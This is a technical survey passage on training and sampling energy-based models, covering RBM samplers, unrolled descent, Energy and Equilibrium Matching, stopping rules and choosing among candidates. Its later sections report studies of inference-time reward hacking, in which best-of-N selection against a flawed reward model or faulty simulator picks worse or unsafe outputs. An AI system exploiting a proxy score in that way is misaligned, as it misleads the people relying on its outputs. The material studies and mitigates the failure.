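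### Better sampling for Boltzmann machines

In restricted Boltzmann machines, persistent chains have most trouble when the data form separate clusters. During training, the mixing time peaks sharply each time the weights pick up a new direction that splits the data, and the chains then lag behind the model's distribution. Béreux and colleagues avoid the early peaks by computing the main directions of the data in advance and fitting a simplified machine that contains only those directions. This fit is a convex problem with a single best solution, and they can draw independent samples from the fitted machine without a chain. Training then continues with ordinary persistent chains.

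On clustered data, such as images of only the digits 0 and 1, the pretrained machines had a higher likelihood on test data and put the right number of samples in each cluster. Pretraining had little benefit on faces or on the full set of digits, each of which forms one compact cloud. Memory limits pretraining to about four directions. In long training, the chains eventually leave equilibrium again, and Béreux and colleagues suggest combining pretraining with a better sampler.

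They also propose such a sampler, called parallel trajectory tempering. It runs copies of the model saved at different stages of training side by side, and sometimes proposes that two neighbouring copies exchange their current states. Let the later copy have energy E₂ and state a, and the earlier copy energy E₁ and state b. The exchange takes place with probability

min(1, exp([E₂(a) − E₁(a)] − [E₂(b) − E₁(b)])).

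This rule leaves the steady state of both copies unchanged. Early copies have low barriers, so states move freely between clusters and then pass up to the final model. The standard alternative, parallel tempering, uses copies of the final model at different temperatures. In clustered data, however, a whole cluster can vanish abruptly as the temperature changes, and then few exchanges succeed. On three clustered datasets, the trajectory method produced more jumps between clusters than every other sampler tested, even after counting the steps of all the copies.

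The method takes extra memory and computation because it stores the earlier models and runs them together. Béreux and colleagues expect it to work for any energy, but they tested it only on restricted Boltzmann machines. A faster sampler has to be used during training to repair the energy. If it is applied only after training, it reaches the same steady state sooner, and if that state is bad, the samples also become bad sooner.

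Süleymanoğlu adjusts the sampling temperature during training instead. The method raises the temperature when the fraction of units that change per step falls below its recent average. But that average then falls too, so a sampler that has been frozen for some time no longer triggers a correction. The experiments use only handwritten digits, and the stability proof holds only locally.

### Wider coverage in unrolled training

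If the start, step count and step size are fixed, unrolled training can fit the right answer with the energy's minimum almost anywhere. Varying the step count narrows down where the minimum can be, as the quadratic example showed, and varying the step size has a similar effect. Suppose a quadratic energy is trained to reach an answer of 3 in two steps from 0, with a step size of 0.8 in half of the runs and 1.2 in the rest. To reach 3 exactly with both step sizes, the energy must have a curvature of 1 and a minimum at 3.125.

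Gladstone and colleagues randomize the step size and the number of steps, add noise, and store earlier predictions in a replay buffer. A later update can continue from a stored prediction, so training applies the answer loss to predictions that have taken more steps than any single training run contains, without backpropagating through all of those steps.

The table shows the effect of leaving out each part, tested on a task about balanced brackets that differs from the training text. It gives the percentage improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, when the model takes more steps than usual. In the last column, the model also makes several predictions and keeps the one with the lowest energy.

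| Training | Longer runs alone | Longer runs and lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

Using random step sizes during training matters most. Without them, longer runs made the predictions slightly worse, and choosing predictions by energy hardly helped. When the number of training steps per run was fixed, longer runs did not improve the predictions.

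The results for noise and replay are less favourable than the general advice to use them suggests. In a single long run, the models trained without noise or without replay improved about twice as much as the full version with all four parts. The full version wins only when the user also selects by energy, and even then it leads the version without replay by less than one point. Gladstone and colleagues explain that training with noise explores more of the energy but favours any single path less. This fits the table, where selection adds 11.5 points to the full version and nothing to the version without noise.

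Each figure measures improvement over the same model's ordinary prediction, so a model that starts out worse has more room to improve. The table doesn't show which version ended with the lowest perplexity. It also covers only one task, and a gap of a point or less could easily change in another training run.

### Tying convergence to correctness

Among the unrolled methods, the energy model for puzzles by Chen and colleagues has the best evidence of working on longer runs. Its training runs had at most four segments and 78 descent steps. On Sudoku, single-run accuracy was 92.0% after 8 segments, 96.8% after 16, 98.7% after 32 and 99.4% after 64. These runs had up to 1,344 steps, about 17 times the training maximum.

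The convergence loss mentioned earlier, which ties settling to correctness, works as follows. Let r be the average relative change in the internal state over the last two steps of a segment. The method turns r into a score between 0 and 1,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ)),

where δ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the score changes around it. The convergence loss is −log p if the decoded answer is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong.

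For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. A run whose state changes by 10% per step has a score of 0.95, so its loss is 0.05 if its answer is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. At a change of 40% per step, these two losses are reversed. Training therefore slows down runs that have found the right answer and keeps the others moving. This addresses the wrong but stable answers that Ren and Liu found in a similar reasoner, at least for puzzles like those in training.

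#### What noise adds to the convergence loss

The noise in each step makes this loss harder to satisfy. On Sudoku, the noise starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05 over the segments, for states with a typical entry size of 1. On a flat energy, noise of 0.4 would change the state by about 38% per step, well above the threshold. Early on, a correct run can get a low loss only if the descent step undoes much of each random disturbance, so the energy has to curve upwards around the answer. An answer at the top of a hill, like the one at 3 in the earlier example, would fail. By the last segment, the noise moves the state by only about 5%, and a flat energy would pass. This is a calculation from the published settings, and Chen and colleagues did not test the noise separately.

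#### Random steps and the sphere

Each training run also draws a new step size between 200 and 250 for every segment, along with a random number of steps. At test time the step size is always 250. After every step, the method rescales the state so that the 256 numbers for each cell of the puzzle have an average square of 1, which puts each cell's state on a sphere of radius 16.

The projection onto the sphere prevents a run from escaping to infinity. In an unbounded space, an energy can fall forever as the state grows, as happened with image contrast. A continuous energy on a sphere always has a lowest point, though that point may still be a wrong answer. Removing the projection at test time sends the run into a region that training hardly visited.

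#### The ablations

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the Sudoku model at a time.

| Version | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, one trajectory per puzzle | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
| Learned halting signal instead of the convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| Directly learned update instead of an energy gradient | 60.05% | 76.59% |
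| Two trajectories per puzzle in training | 99.36% | 99.90% |
| Four trajectories per puzzle in training | 99.27% | 99.70% |

A fixed step size more than doubles the single-run error, from 1.04% to 2.41%, a much smaller effect than in the text models. Removing the convergence loss also removes the halting signal, which accounts for most of the drop. The 6.5-point gap between the full method and the version with a learned halting signal is therefore a fairer estimate of what the loss itself adds. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and no row tests the random step count, the noise or the projection separately. The table also doesn't show whether a change harms accuracy at the training length or only in longer runs.

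Running two or more trajectories per puzzle widens the region that training covers. Each trajectory starts from different noise, and training applies the loss only to the one currently closest to a correct answer. The others continue and may be selected later. However, a trajectory stuck at a false minimum may never be the closest, so training may never correct it. That could be one reason why four trajectories did no better than two.

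On the N-Queens and graph-colouring puzzles, some training runs start from a correct solution mixed with noise in a random proportion. These starts cover the region around that solution, and runs from pure noise may miss it.

The full method requires second derivatives and long training runs. The small Sudoku model, with 1.8 million parameters, trains in three hours on one GPU. On N-Queens and graph colouring, training took 1.2 to 3.7 times as much computation as it did for GRAM, a reasoning model that has no energy function.

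### Setting the slope around the data

Training can avoid most or all sampling runs by creating points between noise and data and specifying the energy's slope at each one. The methods differ in what they require at the data points.

#### Annealed energies

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum's 2024 method trains the energy's slope at a noisy answer to equal the added noise. With one correct answer y*, the ideal slope at y is y − y*, so the ideal energy is a simple bowl with its minimum at y*. With several correct answers, the ideal slope at y points away from the average of those that could have produced y.

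Suppose 1 and 5 are equally good answers and the noise has standard deviation s. The ideal slope is

(y − 3) − 2 tanh(2(y − 3)/s²).

The energy's curvature at 3 is 1 − 4/s². If s is above 2, the energy has a single minimum at 3, halfway between the answers. If s is below 2, 3 is a local maximum with a minimum on each side, and at s = 1 these minima are within about 0.001 of 1 and 5. Wide noise makes the energy smooth and easy to descend, but puts the minimum in the wrong place. Narrowing the noise corrects this but creates a barrier between the two minima.

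Annealing trains a sequence of energies at different noise levels and descends them from the widest noise to the narrowest. Extra steps help only at the narrow end, because a long run on a wide-noise energy settles at the average. In high dimensions, each level also covers only a thin shell around the answer. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of 3,072 dimensions almost always lands about 55s from the answer, so one level provides little direct evidence about the slope much closer or farther away.

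#### Energy Matching

Flow matching, a common way to train image generators, teaches a network the velocity that carries noise to data in a fixed time. *Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a scalar energy. Its transport loss pairs each image with a noise sample and trains the energy's downhill slope along the line between them to match the image minus the noise.

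The slope that the transport loss requires doesn't shrink near the image. If the start is 0 and the data point is 3, the slope is −3 along the whole path, so a run reaches 3 at time 1 and would be at 6 at time 2 if the slope stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, Balcerak and colleagues found that with the transport loss alone, image quality dropped sharply once sampling continued past time 1, because there was no basin to hold the images.

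One method adds a contrastive loss to its transport loss, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of Langevin samples. Half of the sampling runs start from noise and half from real images, so training covers both the path to the data and the area around it. The CIFAR-10 model was trained for 145,000 updates with the transport loss alone, then for only 2,000 with both losses. It scored 3.34 on a measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best earlier single energy in the comparison scored 8.61, and a large cooperative diffusion recovery model scored 3.68.

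Image quality levelled off by time 3.25, whereas the sampling runs in training ended at time 2. This is a clear improvement over the transport loss, but the final runs are only about 1.6 times as long as those in training. The contrastive phase still uses short-run sampling, so the tests with much longer runs remain necessary. Computing the gradient of the energy can also raise memory use by 20–40%.

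#### Equilibrium Matching

Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, change the target so that the slope reaches zero at the data. They mix an image x with noise ε to get

x_γ = γx + (1 − γ)ε,

and train the slope at x_γ to equal (ε − x)c(γ). The factor c(γ) is zero at γ = 1, where the mixture is the image itself. Unlike a diffusion model, the network doesn't receive γ, so it has to learn one slope for each point.

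The simplest choice is c(γ) = 1 − γ. Since x_γ − x = (1 − γ)(ε − x), the target is then x_γ − x, the slope of a bowl centred on the image. Image quality was better when c stayed at 1 until γ = 0.8 and then fell to zero, which keeps the slope steep far from the data and rounds off the bottom. In small models, this change improved the score from 50.47 to 38.34. The largest model scored 1.90 on ImageNet, compared with 2.06 for a flow-matching model of the same design.

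Several tests suggest that the learned slopes still work outside the usual sampling procedure. With 250 steps, image quality stayed good across a wide range of step sizes, while flow matching worked only near the step size that made its total time equal to 1. The model also produced better images when it started from partly noisy photographs than from pure noise, whereas flow matching that wasn't given the noise level did worse.

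Wang and Du prove that for an ideal model trained on a finite set of images, every training image is a point of zero slope. With the simple choice of c, each training image attracts nearby runs, and all other points of zero slope are weighted averages of training images. Their proof that these averages are unstable requires an additional assumption about how well separated the images are, so a false minimum that blends several images is still possible. The proof of attraction also doesn't cover the version of c that gave the best pictures.

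The main model behind these results outputs a slope directly, and that slope need not belong to any scalar energy, so the model is not a learned energy in the strict sense. Wang and Du measured the slope's rotational part and found small raw values, but whether they count as small depends on the size of the slope's derivatives. When they trained a true scalar energy with the same target, the score worsened from 57.54 to 73.40 or 75.53, depending on how they built the energy. Fine-tuning from the main model improved the scalar energy's score to 63.93.

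The scalar version also shows that a correct slope at the data doesn't ensure correct energy levels elsewhere. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 image had lower energy than a house-number image only 55% of the time, and lower energy than a texture image 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. A CIFAR-10 image did have lower energy than a single-colour image every time.

| Objective | Slope at the data | Direct comparison of energy levels |
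|---|---|---|
| Annealed energies | Close to zero at the narrowest noise level | Correct answer against a corrupted copy |
| Energy Matching, transport loss alone | Not zero | None |
| Energy Matching, both losses | Balances the sampling noise if sampling converges | Real images against the model's samples |
| Equilibrium Matching | Zero | None |

Training the energy's slopes may be enough for a user who only runs descent, but someone who ranks candidates by energy has more reason to prefer an objective that compares energies directly.

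### Penalizing low energy away from the data

When designers know what a false minimum looks like, they can remove it with little downside by restricting the form of the energy. For mazes, Chen and colleagues define the energy as a sum with one term per cell. When these terms could be negative, the network learned negative values for cells on the path, so a long detour could have lower energy than the shortest route. They then passed each term through a function that is always positive. With this change, the network gave path cells higher values than open cells, which raised the energy of detours.

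A conservative objective is more general. In offline design optimization, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues add a penalty to the prediction error. They run gradient ascent on the current model's predicted score, starting from known designs, then train the model to score the resulting designs lower relative to the known ones. For an energy function, the equivalent is to raise the energy wherever the search goes. This is close to the maximum-likelihood update, except that the model is also trained to match the labelled scores at the data.

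The earlier straight-line example shows both the benefit and the limit. Without a penalty, the line fitted to the past designs has a slope of 1.5. Let T be the step size times the number of search steps in training, and let α be the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives a slope of

1.5/(1 + 48αT).

With α = 0.02 and T = 1, the slope is 0.77. A search of the same length from the best past design, 0.5, ends at 1.27, where the true score is 0.93. Without the penalty, it ends at 2, where the true score is 0. But the line still has no maximum, so a search three times as long ends at 2.80, where the true score is −2.2. A more flexible model could turn downwards beyond the training searches, but it could learn where to turn only from the penalty's search points.

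A gradient penalty limits how steep the energy can be, usually by adding a loss when the slope at sampled points is too large. This stops the slope of a Wasserstein GAN's scoring network from growing without limit and makes each step more predictable, but it does little about minima far from the data. Noise images are about 42 units from CIFAR-10 photographs. Even if the slope never exceeds 1, the energy can be 42 units lower at that distance, which makes the probability density about 10¹⁸ times as high. Penalizing the slope at the data points makes them stationary, but a stationary point can be a maximum instead of a minimum.

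### Networks that settle without an energy

Anil and colleagues tested networks that need not follow an energy. Training changes that made the final state depend less on the start, such as randomizing the starting state and varying the run length, also improved results on harder problems. Changes with the opposite effect made results worse. Random starts and varied run lengths also help unrolled energies, which suggests that much of their benefit comes from varying the training runs rather than from having an energy.

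Equilibrium Reasoners, a 2026 system by Benhao Huang, Zhengyang Geng and Zico Kolter, also has no energy function. For each puzzle, it learns states that attract the run. It uses noise and damping, which shortens each update, to help runs converge to valid solutions. On the same Sudokus, a single run solved 93.0%, compared with 99.4% for the energy model of Chen and colleagues. Equilibrium Reasoners needed 128 runs to reach 99.8%.

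A network can therefore benefit from longer runs without a learned energy. The energy does seem to help in Chen and colleagues' design, where replacing its gradient with a directly learned update lowered accuracy to 60.05%. But they had developed the other settings for the energy version, so the directly learned update might do better with its own settings. The energy also provides a number for comparing finished runs, which a directly learned update does not.

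### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy to try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality peaks at the training length | Convergent training with tuned noise and stored images | Slow, and chains may not cross between kinds of image |
| Sampling is too slow to converge at each update | Diffusion recovery likelihood | Long-run evidence applies with the bowls in place |
| Chains stay in one cluster of the data | Pretraining on the main directions, trajectory tempering | Tests cover only restricted Boltzmann machines |
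| Energy goes flat | More noise per step, matched to the step size | Noise that suits narrow directions is slow in broad ones |
| Answers drift after the last training step | Random step sizes and counts, replay | Replay and noise can weaken a single long run |
| Runs settle at wrong answers | Convergence loss tied to correctness | Needs known answers in training |
| Runs overshoot the data | Zero slope at the data, or a contrastive loss there | A zero slope doesn't set energy levels |
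| Several answers blur into their average | Annealed noise levels, or matching each run to its closest answer | Wide-noise levels still have their minimum at the average |
| Energy falls without limit | Projection onto a bounded set | The lowest point can still be wrong |
| Search finds distant false minima | Conservative penalty at the points the search reaches | A longer search can go past them |

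## When to stop and which result to keep

Most of these remedies require retraining. Someone who has only the finished weights can still decide how long each run lasts, how many runs to make and which result to keep. Dai and Du describe extra steps and restarts as separate ways to use computation, because steps refine one candidate and restarts supply more candidates to choose from. Either can also lead to more false minima.

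### Four stopping rules

**Stopping at the training step count** is the only rule the training loss directly supports, and it is usually the right one for image energies trained with short runs. It misses any gain from further steps, and its result depends on the starting point. In the earlier example, two steps from 0 reach the correct answer of 3 on the way to a minimum at 4, but two steps from 3 end at 3.75. A user who tries to refine another program's correct answer with the usual number of steps can therefore make it wrong.

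**One rule is to end each run when its energy enters the range measured on held-out real data.** This stops an image before it becomes oversaturated and gives more steps to runs that start further away. It doesn't catch bad images with ordinary energies, such as those that reached the range through grain too faint to see. It also leaves every result at the upper edge of the range, so the set is not a fair sample. Puzzles have no such range, because their energies are comparable only for the same input.

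Waiting until the energy stops falling is riskier. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient ascent on a learned score for DNA sequences kept raising the predicted score, but a gap opened between that prediction and the score from the reference model used as a stand-in for the true score.

**Stop when the gradient is small.** Wang and Du stop each image when the size of the gradient falls below a threshold, which saves up to 60% of the network evaluations at similar quality. The rule suits their model because training sets the slope to zero at real images. Other training methods may not connect a small slope with a good result, yet descent finds small slopes anyway. On a smooth energy with a lower bound E_min, and with small enough steps, Wang and Du show that the smallest squared gradient in K steps is at most

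2(E(x₀) − E_min)/(ηK),

whether the minima are good or bad.

In *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026) study puzzle energies that sum one learned term per constraint. They prove that such a sum can have a stable local minimum that attracts every nearby run, even though its energy is higher than the global minimum. They fix this by making each term convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum of the continuous version of the puzzle. That point can still decode to an invalid answer unless every state that decodes wrongly has clearly higher energy.

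The gradient rule doesn't work for a sampler with full noise. In a correct Gaussian model of 3,072 independent numbers with variance 1, the gradient at a typical sample has a norm of about 55, however long the sampler runs. A user also can't copy a threshold from another model, because doubling the energy and halving the step size gives the same descent with twice the gradient.

**A run should stop when its score on an outside check stops improving.** The check can be a simulation, a human judgement or a program that verifies a Sudoku, as long as it doesn't use the energy. If the check is exact, the run can end at the first answer that passes. If it gives only a score, stopping when the score stalls can end the run too early. Ren and Liu found that progress on a single puzzle can stall for many updates before the right answer appears. It is better to set a step limit using the average score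 at each step over many held-out problems. The highest average is partly due to luck, so the chosen limit needs a test on new problems.

### The gradient rule on Sudoku

Chen and colleagues check the gradient after each segment of 21 descent steps and stop when it falls below a threshold or after 64 segments. Training used at most four segments. The table shows how the threshold affects accuracy on the hard Sudokus.

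| Gradient threshold | Average segments | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, lowest energy of eight | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 99.41% | 99.92% | None |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 99.41% | 99.92% | 8.0 times |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 99.41% | 99.92% | 10.8 times |
| 1 | 3.5 | 99.41% | 99.88% | 17.4 times |
| 2 | 3.5 | 98.81% | 99.89% | 17.6 times |
| 5 | 2.1 | 74.22% | 95.66% | 29.7 times |

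A threshold of 0.2 keeps the full accuracy with 10.8 times less computation, because it stops early on puzzles that settle quickly. Giving every puzzle exactly eight segments solves only 92.0% in a single run. The gradient rule solves 99.4% with an average of 5.6 segments, because the few hard puzzles can still take up to 64.

At a threshold of 5, single-run accuracy collapses, and its standard deviation across three trained copies of the model is 14 points. A threshold near 5 could work for one copy and fail for another, so a retrained model needs a new threshold sweep.

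With the 0.2 threshold, eight runs take 345 times less computation than the 128 runs of Equilibrium Reasoners and are slightly more accurate. Early stopping accounts for a factor of about 11, because the figure for Equilibrium Reasoners assumes that every run goes to its full length. Without early stopping on either side, the eight runs take about 32 times less computation.

The gradient is informative in this system partly because the convergence loss trained correct runs to settle and wrong ones to keep moving. But the lowest energy was a better guide to the right answer than the smallest gradient. Chen and colleagues warn that a small gradient can mark a spurious minimum. Choosing by energy did almost as well as an oracle that knows the solution and picks a correct run whenever there is one, so most of the remaining errors must be on puzzles that no run solved.

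All the tests use structured puzzles, and the benefit varies even among those. On mazes, choosing the lowest-energy result of five runs raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.3%. Part of the problem is that the benchmark accepts only one stored path, even when others are equally short. When any shortest path counts as correct, accuracy still rose only from 94.1% to 94.8%.

### Restarts or longer runs

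Chen and colleagues also varied the number and length of runs together. Each entry is the Sudoku accuracy when the model keeps the lowest-energy result.

| Runs per puzzle | 8 segments each | 16 segments | 32 segments | 64 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.04% | 96.83% | 98.74% | 99.41% |
| 3 | 98.21% | 99.37% | 99.73% | 99.85% |
| 5 | 99.15% | 99.69% | 99.84% | 99.90% |
| 8 | 99.57% | 99.81% | 99.89% | 99.92% |

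Eight runs of eight segments take the same computation as one run of 64 segments and reach similar accuracy (99.57% and 99.41%, respectively). The difference is about as large as the variation between trained copies. The eight short runs can run in parallel, so they finish sooner.

Restarts help less than independent attempts would. A single run of eight segments fails on 8% of puzzles. If failures were independent, eight such runs would all fail on about one puzzle in 600 million, but eight runs leave 0.43% of puzzles unsolved. Except where a run succeeded and selection by energy kept the wrong one, the failures must cluster on particular puzzles. Lengthening each of the eight runs to 64 segments solves most of the remaining puzzles, leaving 0.08% unsolved.

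More steps may help if a failed run's answer is still changing, but once the run has settled, a restart is more useful, provided that it differs from the first run. The model that Ren and Liu studied always begins from the same state, so they had to change the input or the weights to get a different run. Voting over nine relabelled versions of each puzzle raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, while voting over ten checkpoints instead raised it to 64.2%.

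Parallel Energy Minimization, which Roketlishvili and colleagues use as a comparison, advances many candidates together. It repeatedly copies those with low energy, drops others and adds noise. This shifts computation away from high-energy basins, but the copies would also gather in a deep false minimum because its energy is low.

If a problem has several correct answers, keeping only the lowest-energy result discards useful ones. On 8 by 8 chessboards, 20 runs by Chen and colleagues found 98.1% of the distinct N-Queens solutions. With an outside check to identify valid solutions, all of them can be kept. Someone drawing samples from a density should keep all the runs, because selecting by energy changes the distribution.

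### Rejecting low-energy candidates

*LiST* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't always use the lowest-energy candidate. Its system adapts a frozen language model to each input by mixing LoRA adapters, small add-on modules already trained on different tasks. A candidate is a set of mixing weights. The energy measures how uncertain the model's output is, with penalties for weights far from a default mix, mixes far from the target task, and outputs that vary between repeated randomised passes.

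Larger drops in energy generally came with larger gains on the task, but some low-energy candidates with large constraint violations made the results worse. The system therefore accepts a candidate only if it lowers the energy by more than a set margin and its worst violation stays below a limit. Otherwise, it uses the default mix.

On a set of language tests, the average score was 82.8 when the system accepted every candidate. It was 86.6 with a rule based on energy alone, 86.9 with one based on violations alone and 87.7 with both. The combined rule rejected about 60% of candidates. A stricter energy margin rejected 88% and lowered the score to 86.8.

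This supports the acceptance rule more than it informs us about learned energies, because Shao and colleagues designed their energy by hand. The overall benefit is also small. The task's own adapter scored 87.35 when used alone, without search.

A feasibility rule works only if it measures violations correctly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this with a simulated robot. The robot's control network proposed N movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors chose the best. At the same saved decision points, they then allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the search found more movements whose danger the simulator missed. A program can check the rules of Sudoku exactly, so they don't have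 this weakness.

More candidates helped overall. Across 60 task settings, the rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. In one group of tasks, the rate fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The size of this drop is uncertain because Khattar and colleagues picked that group for showing the effect, and it had only 50 episodes per setting.

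### How many candidates to compare

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose the number of candidates by calibration. Let u be a candidate's rank by energy, as the fraction of candidates with higher energy, and let q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The lowest-energy candidate of n has rank density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected quality is

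Q(n) = ∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which this curve turns. It needs true scores for a sample of candidates, but only once. Suppose quality equals u up to 0.95 and is zero for the lowest-energy 5%. Then

Q(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹,

which peaks at 0.62 for n = 4 and falls to 0.07 for n = 50.

One batch of M scored candidates is enough to estimate how the selected result changes with n, the number of candidates sampled. If the batch is ranked from highest to lowest energy, the lowest-energy candidate among n random picks with replacement has rank i with probability (i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches M. With M = 100 and n = 100, the lowest-energy candidate in the batch gets 63% of the weight.

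Q(n) can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded quality. Suppose an answer is right only if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999. The chance that the winner is right is 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 50 and 63% for n = 1,000. Their claim holds if quality rises and then falls at most once as rank increases. It's safer to plot the curve over the whole range in use than to stop at its first decline.

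#### Hedging the choice

Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also tune, picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(−βEᵢ). The choice is random when β is zero and almost always the lowest-energy candidate when β is very large. If β is fixed and there are many candidates, the result's distribution is close to one proportional to p₀(x) exp(−βE(x)), where p₀ is the distribution of the candidates. This is the penalized optimum from the reward-energy identity, so adding candidates improves the approximation to that optimum instead of pushing the choice further and further from p₀.

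In one experiment, the proxy score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave 10% more expected true reward than always taking the candidate with the best proxy score.

Khattar and colleagues found smaller gains with the robot. For three kinds of simulator error, the best soft setting with 75 candidates raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, from 47.8% to 52.2% and from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each kind needed a different β, and they chose the best values on the same episodes they report, which biases the comparison in favour of soft selection.

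#### Penalizing unusual candidates

Another approach stays near the reference by penalizing each unusual candidate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts them poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward. On school mathematics problems, choosing by reward alone reached a peak accuracy of 79.3%, which fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1%. They think an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original, is too cautious because it treats all unusual answers alike.

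With 512 candidates on a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, the reward alone was right 1.7% of the time, the combination 11.0%, and the penalty alone 22.1%. The reward was misleading on these tasks, and a modest penalty could not make up for it. Anyone adding such a penalty to an energy should also test the penalty alone. Typical answers for training the small network could come from the end points of ordinary runs.

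#### Combining several energies

Averaging several energy functions reduces errors that they don't share. In the earlier example with equal quality and error variances, the best of 16 candidates had an expected quality of 1.25. Averaging four networks with independent errors raises that to 1.58. Networks trained the same way on the same data probably share many false minima, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Their units can also differ, so the user should standardise each network's energies for a given input before averaging. If there is only enough compute for one extra network, it may be most useful for choosing among finished runs, because those runs weren't optimised against its errors.

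### Checking the selected results

Checks on random candidates can miss the errors that selection finds. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyses searches in which a learned model screens many designs before an expensive test. A model with high average accuracy can still pick the worst design available. If the model's errors average zero and have no heavy tails, the expected overestimate at the winner of N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ is the scale of the errors. For Gaussian errors, the overestimate does grow in proportion to √(ln N).

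One remedy is to test the winners. Suppose each winner is chosen from 100 candidates and the user wants at most 1% of winners to be faulty. If 300 winners in a row pass, the user can be 95% confident that the fault rate is within that limit. Testing random candidates instead would require showing that at most one in 10,000 is faulty, which takes about 30,000 checks. Across 432 fitted models, the results of a 120-round audit of winners had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with actual search performance. For R², a standard measure of prediction accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33.

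Ma and Zhao let the model propose any candidate but base every final conclusion on true evaluations. An audit's result no longer applies once someone retrains the model or the candidates change. For a learned energy, changing the starting point, run length or number of restarts also changes the candidates.

### A decision worked through

Suppose someone has an energy trained with K = 10 plain descent steps from random starts, and 1,000 held-out problems with known answers. They set aside 500 problems for the final test. On each of the other 500, they make eight runs of 1,000 steps from random starts and one from a slightly disturbed correct answer. They save the answer, energy and gradient size at 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and at some points in between. With these records, they can compare step limits, gradient thresholds and numbers of restarts without further runs.

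The first plot shows accuracy against steps for one run per problem. Imagine that it gives these results.

| Steps | Correct answers | Newly right since the row above | Newly wrong since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 (70%) | | |
| 50 | 400 (80%) | 55 | 5 |
| 200 | 405 (81%) | 14 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 370 (74%) | 10 | 45 |

A limit of 50 steps is a reasonable choice. Going from 10 to 50 steps clearly helps, but the gain after that, with 14 answers corrected and 9 lost, could easily be chance. By 1,000 steps, many runs have moved away from the right answer, so letting every run continue until its gradient vanishes would be a mistake. The runs that started near the correct answer should show the same drift.

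The next plot compares ways of choosing among the eight results at 50 steps. Suppose a random choice is right 80% of the time, the lowest-energy result 88% and an oracle's choice 91%. Choosing by energy then achieves most of the possible gain, which supports using eight restarts but not running each one for longer. If the lowest-energy result at 1,000 steps is right only 70% of the time, compared with 74% for a random choice, long runs are reaching wrong answers with lower energy than right ones.

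The last step is to run the chosen setting once on the 500 problems set aside. If 435 answers are right, the accuracy is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 90%. That figure applies to similar problems with the same weights, starts, step size, step limit and number of restarts.

Other results would permit different choices.

| Outcome | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls soon after step K | Stopping at K |
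| Accuracy levels off and right answers stay right | Runs up to the longest tested length |
| Runs with small gradients are as accurate as full-length runs | A gradient threshold with a step limit |
| Lowest energy is no better than a random choice | Restarts only with an outside check |
| Accuracy of the lowest energy peaks as restarts increase | The number of restarts at the peak, or soft selection |
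| All restarts give the same wrong answer | More varied starts or another model, but not a vote |
| Accuracy is clearly lower on the problems set aside | A new choice of settings, with fresh problems for the final test |

A run on an image energy has no single correct answer, so the first plot has to compare sets of generated images with held-out photographs. If quality peaks at step K, the user should stop there and keep every image. Ranking single images by energy needs its own test against human judgements or another outside measure, because a good score for the set doesn't show that lower energy means a better image.
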